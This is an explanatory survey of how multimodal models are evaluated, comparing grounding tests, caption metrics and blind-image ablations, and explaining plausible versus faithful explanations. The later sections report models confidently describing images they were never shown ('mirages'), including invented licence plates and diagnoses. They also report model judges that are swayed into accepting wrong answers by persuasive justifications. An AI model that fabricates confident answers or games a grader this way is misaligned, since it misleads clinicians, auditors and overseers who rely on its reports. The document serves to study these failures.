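# Referential grounding tests and description scores as measures of whether language models understand what they describe

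## What description scores and grounding tests each measure

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images or video as well as text. Researchers judge how well it handles a picture mainly in two ways. A description score, also called a "topic-level" score, rates a whole description or explanation that the model has written, regardless of which part of the picture each statement is about. A grounding test requires the model to mark the part of the picture that a phrase or an answer refers to. This tests referential grounding, the ability to link a word or phrase to the specific part of the input it refers to. If the input is a document, that part is a paragraph or a table.

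A good result on either measure does not establish that the model understands what it describes. Neither measure shows whether the model's answer depended on the relevant part of the picture. Testing that requires altering the picture and running the model again.

### Two mugs in a kitchen

A model might receive a photograph of a kitchen with a red mug on the shelf and a blue mug with a chipped rim on the table. Three separate claims could then be true of the model. It may describe the kitchen correctly. It may point to the right place when a statement is about one particular mug. And its answer may depend on that part of the photograph, so that changing the mug would change the answer.

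Suppose the model writes that the kitchen has two mugs, a red one on a shelf and a blue one on a table, and that one of them has a chipped rim. A person comparing this with a reference description would find no details missing. The text would deservedly score well, since the task was to describe the photograph. But the description fits a chip on either mug, so a model that wrongly placed the chip on the red mug could have written the same text and earned the same score.

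A grounding test catches that error. The tester supplies a referring expression, a phrase meant to pick out one thing in an image, such as "the mug with the chipped rim", and the model has to mark the mug. The red mug serves as a distractor, an object of the same kind that also fits a careless reading of the phrase. A model that matches only the word "mug" has about an even chance of choosing correctly. The score usually depends on how much the model's mark overlaps with one that a human annotator drew, and fluent prose does not raise it.

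Suppose the tester now asks what colour the chipped mug is, and the model answers "blue" and draws a rectangle around the blue mug. The answer and the location are both correct, but the model may not have used the mug to get the answer. It may have taken the colour from a blue saucer next to the mug, or "blue" may have been the most common answer to similar questions in its training data. The rectangle doesn't rule out either explanation, because once the model has written "blue", it can use that word alone to locate the blue mug, without detecting the chip.

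To find out, the tester covers the blue mug with a black patch and asks again. If the answer came from the mug, it should change, perhaps to "red" or to a statement that no chipped mug is visible. If the model still answers "blue", it did not need to see the mug to give that answer. Black patches are rare in photographs, so covering any part of one may affect the model's answer. As a size-matched control, the tester therefore also covers an equal area elsewhere, such as a stretch of bare wall, and subtracts whatever effect that has.

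Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, make the same distinction for video models that cite a marked region of the picture for each step of their reasoning. They call these citations verifiable because a reader can check whether the region contains what the model reports. They test separately whether the answer depends on the cited regions by blacking them out.

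Failing a grounding test doesn't show that a model's answer was based on the wrong object. A model can base its answer on a blue mug in an image and still draw its box beside the mug, because giving a location is a separate skill.

### How a model receives an image and gives a location

The usual design of a vision-language model has three parts, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains for newcomers. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. A connector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for its own tokens, the words and pieces of words it reads and writes. The language model then processes the visual and text tokens together and produces its output one token at a time.

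Qwen3-VL, a family of multimodal models from the Chinese company Alibaba, follows this plan. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its connector merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. With 16-pixel patches, this would turn a photograph of 1,024 by 768 pixels into 768 visual tokens, each covering a square 32 pixels wide, so the whole chip in the mug might fit inside one square.

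With this design, the model can write a sentence about a mug without reporting the mug's position. In a grounding test it has to output a region, and *LMMs Meet Object-Centric Vision* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the forms that a region can take. A bounding box is a rectangle given by just four numbers, so it fits easily into text. But it cannot follow an irregular shape, so a box around the blue mug also includes the bit of table under the handle. A point is a single pair of coordinates. A mask assigns every pixel to the object or the background, so it can trace the outline of the mug and its handle.

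Most models give points and boxes by writing the coordinates as text (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *MolmoPoint*). Qwen3-VL scales each coordinate from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the image, so the centre is always at 500, 500. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead adds 1,000 special tokens to its model's vocabulary, each standing for one coordinate value. The paper compares this model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 30 grounding benchmarks, so current general-purpose models, as well as specialised ones, are asked for locations.

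Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, suggest that a model that writes coordinates as digits can draw on what it learned about numbers from ordinary text, whereas new coordinate tokens start out with no meaning. But the digit 3 then has to serve both as part of a position and as a count of mugs. Clark and colleagues' model avoids coordinates. It emits one token to select a visual token of the image, a second to select a patch within that visual token, and a third to select one of nine spots in the patch, which gives a precision of about five pixels.

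Language models usually rely on a separate segmentation model, a vision model that outlines objects, to draw masks. *Better, Stronger, Faster, and Broader* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the language model outputs a special token, and the numbers representing that token prompt the segmentation model to draw the mask. In *GenSeg-R1* (2026), the language model writes a box and two points inside the object, and the segmentation model turns them into an outline. Some systems instead have the language model classify the image patch by patch. When a separate model draws the mask, the quality of the mask depends on both models. The language model may have picked the right mug while the segmentation model found its edges, and a ragged outline does not necessarily mean that the language model picked the wrong object.

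### Other uses of the word "grounding"

*Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (Chandu, Bisk and Black, 2021) observed that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use "grounding" for any linking of text to data or to something other than text. Cognitive scientists instead use it for the process by which two speakers establish the shared information they need to communicate. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) lists five senses of the word, two of which are easy to confuse with marking a mug in a photograph.

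One kind of grounding, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call epistemic grounding, links language to stored information. When a model retrieves a kitchen safety guide and then advises against drinking from chipped mugs, its advice is grounded in this sense. The model can give this advice without seeing a photograph or being able to tell which of two mugs is chipped.

The other sense of grounding is conversational. For example, a cook asks for "the old mug", a helper holds up the blue one with a questioning look, and the cook nods. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which builds on work by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, lists signs that people look for to tell whether they have been understood, such as an acknowledgement, a relevant next turn or continued attention. Grounding in this sense succeeds when the speakers agree on what they mean. If both wrongly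 believe that the red mug is the chipped one, they can understand each other about "the chipped mug" and still fetch the wrong one.

Retrieval and reference overlap in one case, when a model cites a particular passage of a document. The citation marks a part of the model's input, and a tester can check it much as one checks a box on a photograph. Coelho Mollo and Millière use "referential grounding" more broadly, for whatever connects words or internal states to things in the world, a matter philosophers dispute.

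### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. Suppose the model answers "blue" and adds that the mug on the table has a notch in its rim. The remark is plausible because anyone can see the notch, but it is faithful only if the notch contributed to the answer.

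The gap is almost inevitable in some systems. Jacovi and Goldberg describe designs in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates a text to accompany each prediction. The component learns to produce text that resembles a good explanation, but nothing guarantees that the text matches what the predictor did. Language models that explain their own answers have a similar problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the models' training makes such explanations plausible by default, and that tuning a model on human feedback may make them less faithful.

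Reading an explanation more closely does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures plausibility, because a person who already understood how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also reject human-supplied correct answers as a test of faithfulness, since these record what a model should do. They were writing about text, but the argument also applies to pictures. A grounding test compares the region the model cites with an evidence region, the part of the picture that human annotators say supports the correct answer. Agreement shows that the model points where a person would, which is good evidence that it has located the right region but does not show whether its explanation is faithful.

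An explanation can help people without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words its answer is supposedly based on. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the meaningful words more convincing, so they trust the correct answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlights never reflect how the system reached its decision.

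"Faithful" can also mean true to the input, a sense that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates from the one above. A summary that adds nothing to the document is faithful in this second sense, and so is the description of the kitchen, regardless of what happened inside the model that wrote it.

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these rest on different assumptions, and their results can differ across tasks and models. Covering the mug, for example, shows whether the answer depended on those pixels. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy note that this does not establish that the model computed its answer through the reasoning it wrote down. Jacovi and Goldberg would stop judging explanations as simply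 faithful or unfaithful. Because an explanation only approximates what the model did and so loses something, they think it is more useful to ask how faithful explanations are for a given model, task or kind of input.

### When someone relies on the explanation

Suppose a radiologist uses a model to draft reports, and one draft mentions a nodule in the left lung and places a box on the scan. If the nodule is real but the box is on a harmless shadow, the radiologist may look at the shadow and dismiss the finding. Even if the box is correct, the model may have written "nodule" because the referral letter described a heavy smoker with a cough, and then boxed the most likely spot. That shortcut does no harm for this patient, but if the next smoker has clear lungs, it will produce an equally convincing draft about a nodule that isn't there. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability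 with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may lead users to believe that a model follows a rationale when it does not.

An auditor may need a model to distinguish two columns of a table, such as this year's revenue and last year's. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of work. The model receives a page, from a business report for example, and has to return an answer and a box around the paragraph, table or picture that supports it. The box can save an auditor time in a long report by showing where to look. But a box around the whole table can be correct and still too coarse to show which column the answer came from.

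Even a box around the right cell doesn't show that the model took its answer from that cell. The model may have reproduced the company's revenue figure from its training data and marked the cell where that figure appears. The auditor would find no error on the page. If the company later restates its accounts, the model may still give the old figure, with a box around the cell that now holds the new one.

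## How descriptions are scored and which errors the scores miss

A radiologist or an auditor can judge a description by reading it, but researchers who compare models on thousands of images need an automatic score. The earliest scores compared a model's caption with reference captions people had written. Newer ones compare the caption with the image, use a language model to grade the caption, or count the questions about the image that a reader could answer from the caption alone.

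### Word overlap with a reference caption

BLEU dates from 2002, when researchers devised it to evaluate machine translation. It counts how many of the candidate's words, and its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. Each count gives a precision, the share of the candidate's sequences that match, and a sequence can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. BLEU multiplies the four precisions, takes the fourth root, and applies a penalty (BP) if the candidate is shorter than the reference:

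BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose the reference caption is "a red mug on the shelf and a blue mug on the table", and a model swaps the colours and writes "a blue mug on the shelf and a red mug on the table". Both captions have 13 words, so there is no length penalty. All 13 words match, and so do all 12 word pairs, because "a red", "red mug", "a blue" and "blue mug" occur in both captions. Of the model's 11 three-word sequences, only "and a red" is missing from the reference. Of its 10 four-word sequences, only "shelf and a red" and "and a red mug" are missing.

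BLEU = (13/13 × 12/12 × 10/11 × 8/10)^(1/4) ≈ 0.92

A caption that is wrong about both mugs scores 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. The correct paraphrase "The shelf holds a red mug and the table holds a blue one" shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so p₄ is zero and so is BLEU. Smoothing the counts, a common remedy, would raise the paraphrase's score above zero but leave it far below 0.92.

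CIDEr, which followed in 2015, was designed for captions. It gives more weight to word sequences that are rare across a collection of captions, so "on the" counts for little and "chipped rim" for a lot. For each sequence length from one to four words, it turns each of the two captions into a list of weights and computes the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when they share nothing. It then averages the four results. The colour swap leaves the lists for single words and word pairs unchanged, so two of the four similarities are 1 whatever the weights. If all sequences had equal weight, the other two would be 0.92 and 0.80, and the average would be 0.93.

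### Matching objects, attributes and relations

SPICE (2016) compares the content of captions and ignores their wording. A parser breaks each caption into objects, attributes and relations, and the score depends on how many the two captions share. From the reference it would extract seven facts: there is a mug, there is a shelf, there is a table, a mug is red, a mug is blue, a mug is on the shelf, and a mug is on the table. The caption with the colours swapped yields the same seven facts, so it gets a perfect score, higher than BLEU gave it.

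*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this weakness to matching the three kinds of fact separately, which loses their binding, the information about what belongs with what. SPICE, however, keeps each colour attached to a noun. If the caption had swapped the colours of a red mug and a blue saucer, "a mug is red" would find no match and the score would fall. SPICE misses the swap when both objects have the same name, which is also when a grounding test has a distractor.

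CAPTURE, a more recent metric for detailed captions, is less strict. *SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that it matches attributes across the whole caption, regardless of the object they describe, so it could miss even a swap of colours between the mug and the saucer. The paper's revised version ties attributes to objects and replaces relation matching with questions. When there is more than one mug, tying "red" to "mug" doesn't establish which one is red, but a question about the mug on the shelf can.

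### Comparing the caption with the image

BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE never use the photograph, so a caption can lose points for a true detail that the reference happens to omit. CLIPScore (2021) needs no reference. It relies on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns an image into one list of numbers and a caption into another. Training made the two lists similar for images and captions that belong together. The score is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero and a scaling factor that spreads out the small similarities typical of real captions:

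CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, caption), 0)

CLIP summarises the whole caption in one list of numbers. *MSD-Score* (Kan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the correct content dilutes a single mistake, such as a mention of a cat that isn't there. CLIP also tends to treat a caption as an unordered collection of words, according to *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026). This can make the two mug captions hard to tell apart, because they contain exactly the same words. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption.

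### Grading by a language model

Most recent metrics use a multimodal model to process the image and caption together. VQAScore is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when prompted with the question of whether the image shows what the caption describes. FLEUR and EXPERT prompt the model for a numerical grade. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) adapts a small version of Qwen3-VL by replacing its output vocabulary with the grades 1 to 5 and training it on human ratings. Its score is the average grade, weighted by probability and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For example, if grades 4 and 5 each have a probability of one half, the caption gets 4.5 before rescaling.

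Koyama and colleagues compared the old and new metrics on a set of captions that experts had rated. On a scale where 100 means complete agreement with the experts' ranking, BLEU reached 31, CIDEr 44, SPICE 45, CLIPScore 51 and RIGEL 60. In another test, each metric had to score a correct caption above a copy with one wrong noun. BLEU did so in 67% of cases with one reference caption, CLIPScore in 87% and RIGEL in 99%. Given these results, there is little reason to judge captions by word overlap today, though papers still report it, partly so that readers can compare new results with old ones.

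### Answering questions from the caption alone

Huang and colleagues' CapProbe benchmark, published in August 2026, uses a language model as a reader instead of a grader. They divided 346 images into 1,868 regions, each showing an object, part of an object or a stretch of background. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote multiple-choice questions about the regions, and three annotators spent 200 hours checking the questions. The final set has 25,650 questions, about 74 per image.

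The model under test describes each image in detail. A language model that cannot see the image, normally Qwen3-32B, then uses the description to answer questions about the image, with "not mentioned" as an option. Coverage is the share of questions for which it picks an answer other than "not mentioned". Effective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, and multiplying the two gives overall accuracy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this was 73.7% × 93.3% = 68.7%.

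This method can catch the colour swap, because a reader of the swapped caption would answer "blue" when asked for the colour of the mug on the shelf, and overall accuracy would fall. It also distinguishes a wrong binding from a missing one. If a description doesn't say which mug is chipped, a reader asked which one it is should choose "not mentioned".

Across 13 models released between May 2024 and June 2026, effective accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 94.5%, while coverage ranged from 36.4% for GPT-4o to 73.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models therefore differed mainly in how much they mentioned, which may partly reflect style. GPT-5.5 reached 47.5% overall with captions averaging 222 tokens, compared with 561 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a model that writes less may have recognised things it left out. All the models did relatively badly on counts, camera viewpoint and attributes.

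The absolute scores depend heavily on which model reads the descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall accuracy was 68.7% with Qwen3-32B as the reader, 43.3% with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 78.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues attribute this mostly to how readily each reader answers "not mentioned" instead of guessing. The three best captioning models kept the same order under all three readers, so comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores. The order may still favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it wrote the notes on every region and many of the questions.

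Every CapProbe question belongs to a region, but the model that writes the caption never has to mark a region. CapProbe is therefore still a description score, though its questions are more detailed than those of its predecessors.

### Which errors current metrics detect

In May 2026, Gomes and colleagues compared metrics on captions with deliberate errors. In most of their tests, a metric scores a correct caption and an altered one for the same image, and passes if the correct caption scores higher, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Winoground is a harder test. Each item has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order, and the metric has to get every pairing right. Guessing succeeds on 16.7% of items, and people succeed on 85.5%. The table gives the percentage of cases each metric got right, using the larger versions of CLIPScore and BEiTScore, which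 Gomes and colleagues propose.

| Error in the caption | CLIPScore | VQAScore | EXPERT | BEiTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong noun | 92.5 | 96.8 | 91.7 | 99.2 |
| Wrong count | 62.0 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Participants in an action swapped | 62.6 | 82.3 | 90.1 | 93.9 |
| Attributes swapped | 70.0 | 93.5 | 90.5 | 94.0 |
| Same words reordered (Winoground) | 9.5 | 44.8 | 28.3 | 34.5 |
| Error late in a long caption | 0.0 | 86.1 | 94.3 | 90.7 |

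CLIPScore detects a wrong noun well but is not far above chance when the nouns are right and their roles are wrong. It scores 0% on long captions because all the errors in that test come after the 77th token, where CLIP cuts off its input, so the correct and incorrect captions always receive the same score. The newer metrics detect most swaps. BEiTScore's lead needs some caution because its training included captions with the same kinds of deliberate error, though a different language model wrote the ones in the long-caption test. All the metrics score well below people on Winoground, the test most like the two mugs.

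Comparing a caption with its corrected copy is also easier than spotting an error in a caption on its own. For the long captions, Gomes and colleagues also measured how well a metric's scores separate correct from incorrect captions across different images, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. EXPERT fell from 94.3 on the paired comparison to 70.3 on this test, and BEiTScore fell from 90.7 to 68.5. A new caption usually comes without a corrected copy, so the lower figures are closer to what a user could expect.

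Agreement with human ratings is the usual evidence that a metric is good, but it is a poor guide to which errors the metric detects. On the expert-rated captions, CLIPScore agreed with people better than VQAScore did (54.7 against 41.0), although VQAScore is far better at detecting swaps. Gomes and colleagues also trained a version of BEiTScore without the deliberately wrong captions. Its agreement with people hardly changed, but its accuracy on errors late in long captions dropped from 90.7% to 73.7%. They attribute this to the rated collections consisting mostly of short captions, which people judge for overall fit.

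The metrics rank differently on longer captions. Kan and colleagues used more than 6,000 pairs of long descriptions in which people had chosen the better one. With ties possible, CLIPScore agreed with the human choice in 32.5% of cases and BLEU in 47.4%. Judges built on models with 7 billion parameters ranged from 46.1% to 58.8%. When Kan and colleagues used CLIPScore to rank the captioning models themselves, its ranking correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.57).

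MSD-Score represents each patch of the image and each word of the caption as its own list of numbers, instead of compressing the whole image and the whole caption into one list each. It groups the patches and the words into a few clusters each and compares the clusters in both directions. Image content with no counterpart in the text suggests an omission, and text with no counterpart in the image suggests an invention. Its scores matched human judgments in 57.6% of the long-caption pairs. For paintings and other complex scenes, where experts had marked the errors in the descriptions, it ranked the description with fewer mistakes higher in 64.4% of cases, compared with 45.3% for CLIPScore.

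Swaps are still difficult to detect. In a test of its design, the clustering method detected 94% of replaced objects but only 64% of swapped ones, probably because every word in the caption still matches something in the picture after a swap.

### Scores that change when the meaning does not

A metric can also respond to details that don't affect whether a caption is correct. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested CLIPScore, the related metrics PAC-S and UMIC, FLEUR, and a judge built on GPT-5. They took photographs with one main object and captions such as "There is a bed", then altered the picture or the wording in ways that should not matter. Three annotators per item checked 480 of the altered pairs. A majority found both versions acceptable in 97% of them, and a majority had no preference in 97%.

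Turning the photograph upside down still raised the scores by about 6 to 8%, and rotating it by ten degrees changed them by 4 to 6%. Scores were about 7 to 9% higher with the object at the bottom right than at the top left. Words that nobody could verify from the picture also affected the scores. CLIPScore rose by about 1% when a caption called an object "American" or "European" and fell by about 7% when it called the same object "African". The GPT-5 judge showed the same tendencies, but more weakly.

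Shifts of this size can change which of two captioning systems scores higher. Agarwal and colleagues considered two systems whose average scores differed by 0.7% and asked how often a harmless edit to an image would reverse their order on that image. With CLIPScore, flipping the image reversed the order in about 28% of cases, and moving the object reversed it in about 36%. Subtracting an estimate of each metric's sensitivity to such edits roughly halved the shifts without much reducing the metric's agreement with other metrics. The main experiments used simple pictures and formulaic captions, but the same tendencies appeared in a smaller set of human-written captions and in 200 photographs with several objects.

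### Explanations that make judges more lenient

Models that grade answers often also see an explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues measured how the explanation affects the verdict. Their benchmark, JUPE, keeps the picture, the question and the proposed answer fixed and varies only the accompanying text. Fourteen multimodal models saw the picture but not the correct answer, and judged the proposed answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details. The proposed answer is wrong in 96 cases and correct in 84.

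Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% when GPT-5.4 mini added a plain justification of 80 to 100 words. The rate was about the same when the answers came with the reasoning that the model had written while producing them (28.6%) or with texts using 41 persuasion techniques, from compliments to threats (29.9%). A plausible justification was therefore enough to make the judges accept more wrong answers, and persuasion techniques didn't increase the effect on average.

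Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also rejected fewer correct answers. With a plain justification, they rejected 12.6% of correct answers, down from 23.3% without one. The average judge rejected about 29 of the 96 wrong answers instead of 41, adding 12 mistakes. But it accepted about 73 of the 84 correct answers instead of 64, which avoided 9. Accuracy alone therefore barely reflects how much worse the judges became at catching errors.

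Cai and colleagues interpret this with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons why a judge's verdicts might change. Discriminability, d′, measures how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures how readily it accepts any answer at all, and a lower value means a more lenient judge. Both follow from the rates at which the judge rejects wrong and correct answers:

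d′ = z(rejection of wrong answers) − z(rejection of correct answers)

c = ½ × [z(rejection of wrong answers) + z(rejection of correct answers)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and lower rates become negative. Plain justifications made the judges more lenient, lowering c by 0.39 on average (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50). They did not clearly change how well the judges told right from wrong, since the average change in d′ was +0.04 and its interval included zero.

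The judges became lenient when the extra text supported the particular answer they were judging. Vague remarks that could accompany any picture made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made all 14 of them stricter, most of them much stricter. They still used the picture, since blanking it out reduced d′ in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation.

Two judges did not become more lenient when shown an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain justification. Its criterion moved by about the same small amount whether the text supported the answer or was merely vague, so the content of the explanation seems to have made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate rose from 28.1% to 38.5%, and its discriminability rose by 0.50. But vague text also raised its discriminability, by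 0.29, and plausible explanations did mislead it on a separate set of questions. The open models were the most susceptible. InternVL3.5-8B's rejection rate fell from 41.7% to 10.4%.

The size of the effect depends on the questions and the set-up. The judges answered only 52% of the main questions correctly on their own. On 70 easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Cai and colleagues ran the commercial models at their lowest reasoning settings in the main experiment, but explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the judges were made to reason first. Telling the judges to be conservative helped on average, but it raised one model's rejection rate by 23 points and slightly lowered another's.

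On a further set of questions about objects in photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when the answers came without an explanation and 57.5% when they came with one. The figure fell to 50.3% when Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named. The box correctly marked the named object, but that object was the wrong one for the question. A judge that receives an answer, an explanation and a box may therefore be easier to mislead than one that receives only the answer.

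### What description scores do well

Description scores are quick to compute. Kan and colleagues measured about 35 milliseconds per caption for CLIPScore and 43 for MSD-Score on a single graphics card, which is fast enough to score every caption a model produces during training. Neither score needs a person to draw regions on new images. CapProbe takes more work to build, but its questions are reusable, and an open model can read the captions.

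Description scores also cover statements that don't refer to a particular part of the image. A description may say that the kitchen is gloomy, that the photograph imitates a 1950s advertisement, or that the photographer stood on a chair. Drawing a box on the image can't show whether these statements are true, and a grounding test doesn't penalise a model for never making them. CapProbe includes questions about lighting, atmosphere and viewpoint as well as objects. It also penalises omissions, whereas a grounding test that supplies the phrase "the mug with the chipped rim" cannot show whether the model would have mentioned the chip unprompted.

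Question-based scores can detect some binding errors too, such as the colour swap, provided that someone has written the right question.

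## Models that describe images they were never shown

Asking a model about the mug in a photograph of a kitchen can show that its description has the wrong colour, but not where it got a correct one. The simplest check is to remove the photograph and ask again. If the model still reports a blue mug with a chipped rim, it can produce that description without seeing the kitchen.

On a benchmark with known answers, researchers run the model once with the images and once without, and compare the two accuracies as a difference or as a ratio:

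blind gap = accuracy with images − accuracy without images

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly with images and 60% without them, its blind gap is 20 percentage points and its mirage score is 60 ÷ 80 = 75%. Neither number is adjusted for lucky guesses. If the questions were all yes/no and the model guessed at random when the images were missing, it would still get about 50% right and have a mirage score of about 63%.

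### Confident answers about missing images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study published in March, introduced the term "mirage" for an answer that describes an image the model never received and expresses no doubt about it. A mirage can happen to be correct, unlike a hallucination, in which the model adds false details to an input it did receive.

The study's Phantom-0 test has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates. Every question is about a picture that the model is not given. GPT-5 checks whether each reply mentions the missing image or expresses uncertainty, and a reply that does neither counts as a mirage. The tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

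The replies were specific. Gemini 3 Pro read the number "BYR 3342" off a Texas licence plate that didn't exist. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide they weren't shown, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the features a pathologist would look for. Such mirages could do harm in medicine. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of absent medical image, 200 times each, and it named a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Its common answers included heart attack and melanoma.

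The mirage rate depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. The diagnosis prompts stated that one image was attached, as software might also do when an upload fails. On Phantom-0, a common instruction to rely on "the visual evidence" raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Models produced fewer mirages in the companies' chat apps than when accessed directly, until the prompt mentioned an attachment.

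Newer models still describe images they were never shown. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, June 2026) tested 14 models on questions paired with a black image or the wrong image. Its figures imply mirage rates on those questions of 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi-K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4. These rates are probably too high, because the judge saw only the reply and looked for signs of uncertainty. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) found that when replies openly said the image was unrelated, a judge of this kind still counted about two thirds of them as mirages.

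When prompted to classify the image first, Claude Opus 4.8 classified only 15% of the black or wrong images as relevant, Kimi-K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%. These models could often detect a problem with the image, but they answered anyway unless prompted to check for one. Several smaller models classified most of the bad images as relevant even with that prompt.

### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six widely used benchmarks without the images. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. On MedXpertQA-MM, which contains expert-level medical questions, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, a blind gap of about 22 points and a mirage score of 67%. Gemini 3 Pro, however, kept slightly less than half of its accuracy on this benchmark and on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, by the study's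 counts.

Results vary far more between benchmarks than between models. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten benchmarks. The table shows average accuracies for six of the benchmarks, in per cent, and the mirage scores calculated from those accuracies.

| Benchmark | Subject | Without images | With images | Blind gap (points) | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
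| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 9 | 84 | 75 | 11 |
| DocVQA | Documents | 12 | 89 | 77 | 13 |
| InfoVQA | Infographics | 34 | 88 | 54 | 39 |
| PathVQA | Pathology | 28 | 46 | 18 | 61 |
| ReXVQA | Chest X-rays | 61 | 74 | 13 | 82 |
| MicroVQA | Microscopy | 57 | 60 | 3 | 95 |

The options in a multiple-choice medical question often narrow down the answer, whereas nobody can guess the total on an unseen invoice. The small gaps may be unreliable because a limit on output length cut long answers short. In the Stanford study, where GPT-5.1 could reason at length, it had a gap of 18 points on MicroVQA. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions asked without images, so it contributes little to the averages.

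Asadi and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, which cannot process images, on 100,000 public questions from the X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, without the X-rays. On the private test set, it outscored every multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. A model can therefore get a top score on ReXVQA without seeing any X-rays. The comparison with radiologists doesn't show who reads X-rays better, because radiologists have no reason to learn how a benchmark's wording hints at its answers.

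Benchmark designers often screen for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. This method seems to miss many guessable questions. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when it was told the image was missing than when the image was left out without mention. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that assumes an image exists exploits patterns it doesn't use when guessing. The instruction to guess may also have made the model reason less carefully, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

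One remedy, B-Clean, filters existing benchmarks. Every model being compared first answers all the questions without images. The tester removes each question that at least one model got right, then compares the models on the remaining questions, with images. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

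That drop is partly due to the filter. It keeps a question only if every model's blind answer was wrong, so the remaining questions are ones where the models' expectations mislead them. The 15.4% accuracy is below the roughly 20% expected from random choice. The filter also removes questions that a model got right by luck. Ahmed and colleagues found that it flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions with their five models, but would have flagged 70% if all five had chosen at random. It flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, excluding yes/no ones, which is better evidence of real clues in the text. Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

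### What models do when they have the image

A model that can guess an answer may still look at the image when it has one, as Asadi and colleagues accept. Someone asked about the colour of the chipped mug might expect it to be blue and check anyway. A high mirage score therefore shows that the benchmark's accuracy figures alone are not evidence of vision, because a model could have achieved most of that accuracy without seeing the images.

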